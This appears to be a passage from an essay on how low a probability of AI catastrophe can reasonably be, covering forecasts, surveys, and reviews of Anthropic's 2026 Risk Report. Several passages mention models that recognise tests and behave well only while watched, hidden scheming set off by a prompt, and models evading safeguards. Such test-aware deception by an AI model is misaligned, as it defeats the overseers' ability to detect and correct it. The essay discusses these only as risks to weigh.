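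Alexander put the tornado at 10^-12, the meteorite at 10^-16 and the bomb at 10^-15, all per second. He gave 10^-4 to a contest between Trump and Sanders, 10^-2 to a tie and 10^-8 to each of the two lottery wins. The exponents add up to 12 + 16 + 15 + 4 + 2 + 16 = 65, so the whole chain has a probability of 10^-65. Anyone who accepts 10^-66 as the probability that the donation succeeds must therefore think the whole chain is ten times more likely.

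The claim that nothing ever has a probability of 10^-66 is false as stated. Alexander's chain would fall below that if the researcher also had to call four coin tosses correctly, and any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67. The card figure is reliable for the same reason as a lottery ticket's odds, but the accident figure is less reliable. Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016 and Sanders came second in the Democratic race, so one in 10,000 was probably far too low for a contest between them. A more defensible rule is that nobody should give an outcome a probability of 10^-66 without a model as well understood as a shuffled pack.

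A donation's effect can be far smaller than the risk it addresses. Suppose that preventing an AI catastrophe took the entire output of the world economy for a century, or roughly $10^16, and that every dollar contributed equally. A gift of $1,000 would then supply 10^-13 of the effort. If the catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening and the full effort was sure to prevent it, the gift would reduce the risk by 10^-15, which is 10^51 times larger than 10^-66. The donation's small size therefore can't justify the lower figure, which would also require near-certainty that the catastrophe is impossible or the research useless.

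The effect could also be that small because safety research might backfire, for example by speeding up AI development. The net effect of a donation is then its chance of preventing a catastrophe minus its chance of causing one, and if the two are almost equal, the difference can be arbitrarily small. Someone who can't tell whether a charity helps or harms may reasonably treat its expected effect as zero, however likely the catastrophe is. Alexander's tornado comparison doesn't apply to this position, because the difference between two probabilities isn't the probability of any event.

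Matthews actually said that he didn't know, which supports his case less than it seems to. Someone who gives even 1% credence to the 10^-17 figure should expect a reduction of at least 10^-19, provided they rule out harm. With 10^52 lives at stake, that is an expected 10^33 lives saved. His objection about the wizard is stronger, and Alexander largely conceded it.

Alexander defended the use of rough numbers. The careers charity 80,000 Hours had estimated that a typical doctor gains patients about 4 years of healthy life per year of work, while donating a tenth of a $150,000 salary could gain 300. Even if the figure for doctors were fifty times too low, the donation would still gain more. In Matthews's case, however, the value of the donation depends entirely on which of his two numbers is closer to the truth.

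Alexander also pointed out that astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid hitting the Earth, that this chance is far above 10^-66, and that the argument from future lives applies to asteroids too. This shows that some extinction risks are real. It has little bearing on Matthews's number, because a donor would still need to know how much $1,000 reduces the asteroid risk.

### One in a million

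On 14 August, Dewey (2015) announced an online calculator in *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* He had built it with Owen Cotton-Barratt for the Global Priorities Project. It estimates the chance that one person's career in AI safety averts an existential catastrophe, which would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Users enter the total risk from highly capable AI, the share of bad scenarios that doubling the safety community would avert, and the community's eventual size.

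Dewey suggested comparing the result with 1 in 10 billion. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they seem to have a lot of influence over the future. If a career in AI safety looks much worse than 1 in 10 billion, a person could probably use their share of that influence better in other ways.

According to Alexander, the tool offered risk estimates from 90% down to 0.01%, and people complained that they could not choose anything lower. This minimum can affect the answer. If a user expects 10,000 safety researchers and thinks that doubling their number would avert a tenth of the bad scenarios, one extra researcher averts about 1 in 100,000 of them. With a risk of 0.01%, the career then has a one in a billion chance of averting catastrophe, which is ten times Dewey's benchmark. With a risk of one in a million, the chance is 1 in 100 billion, a tenth of the benchmark. Neither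 result would be decisive, because Dewey expected the tool to be accurate only to within a few orders of magnitude.

One of the people who complained put the chance of human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Alexander answered him in his second post, about a week after the first, with a version of Yudkowsky's equal-statements test. To justify his estimate, the commenter would have to be able to make a million equally difficult predictions about the next century of technology and be wrong only about once. At 25 predictions to a page, they would fill about 27 books as long as *War and Peace*.

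Scientists and inventors have a poor record with predictions of this kind. Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "the merest moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. The astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared hot-air balloons impossible less than a year before the Montgolfier brothers launched one. Alexander chose these predictions because they failed, so they can't provide an error rate. They still count against an error rate of one in a million, because at that rate experts would have to make about three million equally confident predictions, on average, to be wrong three times.

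Alexander's own readers were also overconfident. Of about 1,400 people who answered a LessWrong survey, about 80 were at least 99.9% sure that intelligent aliens live elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9% sure that they don't. Whichever group is right, at least 80 of these 250 people were wrong. If their confidence had been justified, we would expect fewer than one to be wrong.

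### Routes the commenter may not have considered

Alexander's best argument is that the total probability of human-level AI can't be lower than the probability of its arriving by any one route. Suppose there is a 1% chance that genetic engineering will produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1% chance that tens of thousands of them could then build human-level AI within the century. That route alone has a probability of one in 10,000, a hundred times the commenter's estimate for all routes combined.

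He gives another example from evolution. Perhaps the hard part of designing a brain was over by the time rats evolved, and a human brain is mostly a larger version of a rat's. If this theory has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of building an AI as capable as a rat this century, human-level AI has about a 1% chance.

Alexander overstates what this requires of the commenter when he says that an estimate of one in a million for AI commits a person to an equally low estimate for greatly enhancing human intelligence. Only the probability that engineered geniuses are created and then build human-level AI has to be that low. The commenter could put the chance of creating them at 50%, provided he gave them less than a 1 in 500,000 chance of building it.

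The percentages are also Alexander's guesses, and a sceptic can substitute lower ones. But if a sceptic gives each step of the genetic route a 0.1% chance, that route alone accounts for the entire one-in-a-million estimate, leaving no probability for the rat-brain theory or any route nobody has thought of yet.

This method is easy to abuse. Anyone can invent a two-step route to demons overrunning the Earth, give each step a 1% probability, and arrive at one in 10,000. The steps need some evidence behind them. The routes above had some in 2015, because researchers were already studying the genetics of intelligence and training artificial neural networks.

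### The 2014 survey

Alexander also compared the commenter's estimate with a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. He reports that a sample of the 100 most-cited AI researchers gave human-level AI a more than 70% chance of arriving within a century. They gave superintelligence a 50% chance and existential catastrophe a 10% chance, both conditional on human-level AI arriving. Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.035, or 3.5%.

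By his own description, however, the 10% assumes only human-level AI, so multiplying by the 50% isn't justified. Without it, the chance of catastrophe is 7%. The 3.5% would be right if the researchers had meant a 10% chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists. Both figures are so far above the rival estimate of one in a million that the factor of two hardly matters.

The comparison works even if the researchers aren't good forecasters. Suppose someone gives the 3.5% figure only a 1% chance of being about right, and thinks catastrophe is impossible otherwise. They should still put the risk at 0.035%, or 350 in a million. To get down to one in a million, they would have to give the figure no more than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. That requires a lot of confidence in one's own judgement over that of people who know the field better, even if nobody has a record of forecasting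 such things well.

### The bank and its 10^135

Alexander's last example is about trusting a model too much. In his telling, investment bankers designed a trading strategy and said it had a 1 in 10^135 chance of failing to perform as promised in a given year. The strategy failed the next year, during the 2007 financial crisis.

The number probably goes back to David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs. In August 2007, when some of the bank's funds were losing heavily, he told the Financial Times that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the chance of a loss that large on any one day is about 3 × 10^-138. With 250 trading days a year, it should happen about once every 1.3 × 10^135 years.

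If this is the source, Alexander's story needs correcting. Viniar was describing losses that had already happened, and the odds come from converting his remark into a probability, not from a promise bankers made to investors. The example is therefore weak evidence that people claim absurd levels of confidence, but it is still good evidence that a model's odds can be badly wrong. Even someone who thought there was only a one in a million chance that the normal distribution was the wrong model should have abandoned it after the first day of such losses.

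Alexander used the story against people who refused to discuss the probability of AI risk because it involved "Knightian uncertainty", uncertainty that nobody can put a number on. A bank loses the same money whether or not its model covered the cause of the loss. He concluded that such uncertainty is another reason to avoid extreme probabilities.

### Arrival, catastrophe and prevention

The commenter gave a one in a million chance that human-level AI would arrive. Other sceptics accepted that it might arrive, but gave a one in a million chance that it would cause a catastrophe. Matthews's numbers were for the chance that a donation would prevent one. People can easily mistake a low estimate of the last probability for a low estimate of the others. If human-level AI has a 70% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does, the risk of catastrophe is 7%. A donation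 that would prevent one in a trillion such catastrophes reduces that risk by only 7 × 10^-14.

Alexander's case is strongest on whether human-level AI will arrive, which he supports with several possible routes to it, the survey, and past predictions that failed. The routes give no reason to think that such AI would be dangerous, so his case for a possible catastrophe relies on the survey and the general difficulty of making complicated predictions. This is enough to make an estimate of one in a million look overconfident, unless the sceptic has an unusually reliable argument that AI would be safe. His argument sets no useful minimum for how much one person could help prevent a catastrophe, because one person's contribution can be a tiny or even negative part of the total.

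Bostrom's wording caused some of this confusion. At EA Global he said that people had a "low" probability of making a difference to AI risk, and Matthews and others apparently took this to mean that the danger was speculative. When MIRI asked him about it for *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), he explained that he meant any one person in the audience was very unlikely to save the world from an AI catastrophe, not that a catastrophe was very unlikely. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering for a presidential campaign.

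MIRI considered an AI catastrophe highly probable if nobody worked to prevent it, and said it would move to other research if it thought the risk very unlikely. It also quoted Yudkowsky, who in 2013 had rejected arguments that multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts. He accepted that an extra dollar raises the chance of success only very slightly, as in any large project that either succeeds or fails. In his view, this becomes Pascal's wager only if the whole project has a tiny chance of success.

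### How the forecasts have aged

AI systems in 2015 mostly did one narrow task, but general-purpose systems can now do days of skilled work on their own. One in a million was a very bad estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2100.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong to dismiss AI in 2015. He now works for the grant-making organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on AI risk. He says his mistake was refusing to consider that AI might improve quickly and transform society, not rejecting any particular estimate of the danger. The people he met in 2015 disagreed about the danger then and still do.

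Matthews had assumed that if AI were going to matter so much, financial institutions, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at predicting the future than he had believed, or had less reason to try. He had also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but he was less willing to imagine a machine that could outsmart a person.

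## What probability is left when a reassuring argument is doubted

The sceptics of 2015 were wrong about how far AI would get, but they may still be right that it won't kill everyone. Suppose an argument for their view puts the chance of extinction at 10^-20. No reasoning about a technology this new is reliable enough to support such a number. Rejecting it still leaves us needing a better estimate, which depends on P(X|¬A), here the probability that AI kills everyone if the argument is flawed.

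### One argument, two answers

Suppose two readers both give the argument a 20% chance of being flawed. The first thinks extinction would be far-fetched even then, and puts P(X|¬A) at 0.05%, so her overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.0005, or 0.01%. The second would put the chance of extinction at 50% without the argument, so his estimate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, even though they doubt the argument equally. The 10^-20 contributes practically nothing to either estimate. To reach her estimate without changing his P(X|¬A), the second reader would have to lower the chance of a flaw from one in five to one in 5,000.

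In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom wrote cautiously that if a reassuring analysis has a crucial flaw, the probability of the catastrophe "may be fairly high". This wording allows for the first reader's view that the probability is low.

P(X|¬A) also depends on how the argument fails. Some people once found it reassuring that language models only produce text. That argument has failed, because the models now operate computers, but its failure is only weak evidence about whether they will kill anyone. Someone might also argue that developers' tests would catch a dangerous model. If that argument fails because a model recognised the tests and behaved well until they were over, the failure is a sign of danger, and P(X|¬A) should be higher than the reader's prior.

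### Where the prior comes from

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, has suggested that how worried people remain about a risk mostly reflects how hard the risk is to analyse. He says a person who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of ending very badly by default. If they could then understand the threat much more clearly, there is about a 90% chance that they would become less worried. Tested models and records of past temperature changes give people some of that understanding of climate change. For AI, Garfinkel saw mainly loose analogies, abstract arguments, the single case of human evolution, and experiments on systems that would probably differ greatly from later ones.

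A person can still coherently worry more about AI in the meantime. If clarity has a 90% chance of lowering their estimate from 10% to 1%, it must have a 10% chance of raising it to 91%, because the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes has to equal their current 10%. Toby Ord's position is similar. In *The Precipice* (2020), he called the case for AI risk more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book, but he also gave AI the highest probability, about one in ten this century.

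Garfinkel thinks that when evidence can move people only a little, their starting points matter a great deal, and that these vary widely. People who ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone seem to start near 50% and want evidence to lower that estimate, whereas Garfinkel starts low and needs arguments to raise his. He doesn't know how to settle which starting point is right, and thinks it is a bit unclear what a prior even means here.

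Alexander ran into the same difficulty in "MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", a 2023 reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, who blogs at Marginal Revolution. Cowen had stressed how little anyone can foresee about AI, and Alexander accused him of concluding from total uncertainty that things would be fine. Alexander said that a person who knew nothing about a statement should give it a 50% probability, and that anybody who wants a lower number needs a reason. One possible reason is that none of the perhaps one hundred major inventions since agriculture killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander also counted about a dozen times when a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, and the earlier species died out each time, which suggests a rate near 100%.

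Both counts are weak evidence. Earlier inventions didn't make plans, and if one had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it. The causes of the older species' extinction are disputed, and most people alive today carry some Neanderthal DNA. Even at face value, a hundred inventions without a catastrophe support a probability of around 1% that the next one causes a catastrophe, not one in a million. The sceptic who wants a much lower P(X|¬A) needs reasons specific to AI, just as the commenter on the Large Hadron Collider tried to give reasons specific to black holes. The person who wants 50% also needs such reasons, because "AI kills everyone" is a fairly specific outcome that people know something about.

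The probabilities also have to refer to the same outcome throughout. Garfinkel noticed that discussions had moved from AI quickly wiping everyone out to humanity "losing control of its future", and pointed out that no generation has really chosen its future. A person could, without contradiction, give 0.01% to extinction and 10% to some lasting loss of control.

### Systems with many parts

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in 2024 in Brian Chau's newsletter From the New World, argues directly against this use of doubt. It criticizes the "low percent" view of people who distrust every particular story of AI doom but still give doom in general a 1% or 5% chance. Chau thinks they rely on an intuition that suits small systems, whereas probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 coins all land heads is less than one in a million,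 and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. His less trivial example is the Hamiltonian path, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once. In large random networks, such a path goes from almost certainly absent to almost certainly present within a narrow range of conditions.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't show which side of the threshold a particular network is on. Take a random network of a million points. If each point has 10 links on average, there is almost certainly no Hamiltonian path, and if each has 25, there almost certainly is one. Someone who doesn't know the average, but thinks there is a 95% chance it is 10 and a 5% chance it is 25, should give the path a probability of about 5%. Facts about AI that nobody knows yet could likewise all but settle whether it kills everyone. In the coin example, if there is a one in a million chance that the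 coins are double-headed, the probability of 40 heads is about one in a million, even though it would be far smaller with fair coins.

Chau also argues from history that scientific and industrial revolutions began with a burst of innovation and then slowed, and that all of them reached diminishing returns long before producing anything like a superintelligence. This is some evidence that AI will level off too. But ten revolutions without an exception would lower the chance that the eleventh is different only to about one in twelve, and AI has kept improving since he wrote.

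According to From the New World, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, had a general answer to arguments of this kind. However large a system is, a person's thinking about it is a small system, and small systems fail fairly often. For example, Nanda called himself "a pretty firm atheist", but he put the chance that he would change his mind after long deliberation above 10^-20. A person's credence today should equal the average of the credences they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is. So if Nanda had a one in 1,000 chance of coming to believe in God with 50% confidence, he should already put the probability that God exists at one in 2,000 or higher.

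Chau rejects this for two reasons. First, he argues that historical patterns and mathematical models come with evidence, so a critic should have to present contrary evidence or identify a definite flaw to overturn them. Second, he thinks doubt about one's own reasoning belongs to metaphysical questions like Pascal's wager, where evidence is hard to collect. He finds it suspicious that people who reason from such doubt worry about machine learning instead of theology.

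He is right that evidence should reduce the doubt. A person who has tested an argument thoroughly can trust it more than one who has only thought about it, which is also why Yudkowsky objected to modest epistemology. But demanding a definite flaw goes too far. The Brookhaven collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom found the mistake in its safety case, and until then a critic would have had no flaw to point to. There is plenty of data on machine learning as a whole, but little on whether AI will escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of that risk nascent and says it is hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Companies report how their models do on tests of alignment (whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended), but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests.

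Nanda's argument holds against an estimate of 10^-20, but it doesn't justify a minimum of 1%, and Chau is right to object when people treat it as if it did. One commenter on the post put himself in the low-percent group because he was adding up separate scenarios, such as a powerful agent trained towards the wrong goal, a person deliberately building a destructive system, and a prompt that sets off a model's hidden scheming. He then asked himself whether he had good grounds for each probability or was just reluctant to write zero. If reluctance is the only reason, adding more scenarios will raise the total without any new evidence.

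### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that their method doesn't forbid all action, even if no argument can bring a risk to zero. They imagine a critic who says that nobody can disprove even the risk of destroying the world by dropping a pencil, so the method would forbid dropping it. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses from dropping it and not dropping it cancel out.

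This reply works for many uses of AI. Nobody has a plausible account of how a spam filter would end humanity, and switching one off would not make extinction less likely. The reply doesn't work for an AI that is better than people at planning, research and breaking into computers, because researchers have described ways it could do great harm, and not building it would prevent all of those harms.

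Not building advanced AI could also lead to deaths. Advanced AI might help to prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, and if building it added 2 percentage points to the risk of extinction but removed 3 by preventing other disasters, building it would be safer. But somebody has to estimate both figures. People can treat the two sides as equal in the pencil case because they know nothing that favours either, but they know quite a lot about AI, so they can't just assume the two figures are equal.

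### Doubting that everyone will die

The equation also applies to alarming arguments, so doubt lowers an estimate very close to 1. Suppose an argument makes doom 99% likely, and a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed. If the reader would put the risk at 10% without the argument, the result is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.1, or about 81%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 19%.

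P(X|¬A) matters much less here. The answer would be 79% with the first reader's 0.05% and 89% with the second reader's 50%. To bring the estimate down to about 10%, the first reader would have to give the argument only a one in ten chance of being sound. General reminders that people make mistakes aren't enough to justify so low a figure, so critics have to show what is wrong with the argument itself. This is also awkward for anyone with a very low estimate, because a person who says 0.01% must think there is at most about a one in 10,000 chance that the case for near-certain doom is correct.

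Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of near-certainty that superintelligence would be catastrophic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They say an outcome can be easy to predict even when the details are not, as when someone playing chess against the best program can't predict its moves but knows it will win. This reasoning has the same form as Chau's, with the probability near 1 instead of near 0, and the same weakness. People are sure about chess because they have seen computers win many games, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so confidence that one would be hostile and would win has to come from theory.

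In "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer" (2023), Alexander put the risk at about 33% and gave Yudkowsky's figure as over 90%. Much of the gap came from different expectations about what happens before an AI is strong enough to take over. Alexander hoped that weaker systems would help researchers work out how to align stronger ones, and that some misaligned systems would act too early, fail, and alert everyone. Yudkowsky expected less help and less warning. This disagreement concerns the theory and the model, and it explains far more of the gap than a general allowance for error would.

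People inside the industry give lower numbers than Yudkowsky's, but still worrying ones. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, wrote that he thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that such figures have no data behind them and make a wild claim sound scientific. Nobody has measured this probability, and Hubinger presented his figure as a personal opinion. But the lack of data is an equal objection to an estimate of 0.01%, and a person who declines to give any number still has to decide whether to act on the risk. Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's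 human extinction warning*. Readers could take "meaningful risk" to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

### What researchers and forecasters say

Estimates as low as one in a million are now rare among prominent people in the field. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a leading sceptic, has put the risk below 0.01%. The argument from fallibility doesn't refute him, because someone who is 99% sure of the case for safety and would put the risk at 1% without it arrives at about 0.01%.

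The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) over four months in 2022 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, and 89 experts. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments and then revised their forecasts, but the gap between sceptical and worried forecasters hardly narrowed. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%.

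AI researchers as a group are closer to the experts. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effects of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. We can't infer their probability estimates from this, because someone who puts the risk at 1% might well want to slow down.

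Some of the tournament's forecasts can already be checked. The institute reported in 2025 that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year. AI systems reached it in July 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters and the public also underestimated progress in the 18 months up to October 2026, and that AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, it seems to have solved one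 in September 2026.

Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collected forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and the median forecast was close on most benchmarks. The median for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low.

None of these scores measures how well anyone judges the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster's 0.4% came from an 80% chance that AI far more capable than people arrives this century and a 0.5% chance that it then kills everyone. Learning that such AI will certainly arrive would raise the estimate only to 0.5%. If the forecaster had started from a 4% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of extinction afterwards, the same news would raise it to 10%. The record on benchmarks is good evidence about the chance of arrival but almost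 none about the chance of extinction afterwards. No one will be able to score forecasts of extinction in the ordinary way, because nobody would be left to do so if extinction happened.

### A low-risk argument under review

AI companies now write their own reassuring arguments, and outsiders have begun to check them. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to July of that year. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The claims back each other up, much as Giddings and Mangano's arguments about black holes did.

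How much several reassuring arguments together reduce the remaining probability depends on whether they can fail together. Anthropic cites four kinds of evidence against unnoticed misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. If each had a 30% chance of missing a badly misaligned model, and they failed independently, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. A model that knows when people are testing it might evade several at once, and the chance that all four miss it could then be nearer 30%. Anthropic's report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities than Anthropic believes.

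METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They attributed the low risk mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less to safeguards and alignment training. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing.

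The equation isn't METR's, but it shows how somebody can accept a conclusion while distrusting the argument for it. Suppose there is an even chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that models as limited as July's would have only a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in 20,000 to the risk. Now suppose a company makes an equally good argument about a model capable of taking over, for which P(X|¬A) is 20%. The same even chance of a flaw adds 10 percentage points, so an argument that is good enough for one model can be far too weak for its successor.

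Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in its previous report to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed at the time. METR (2026) found in May that the previous report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for a separate danger, that AI will speed up research faster than people can manage. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
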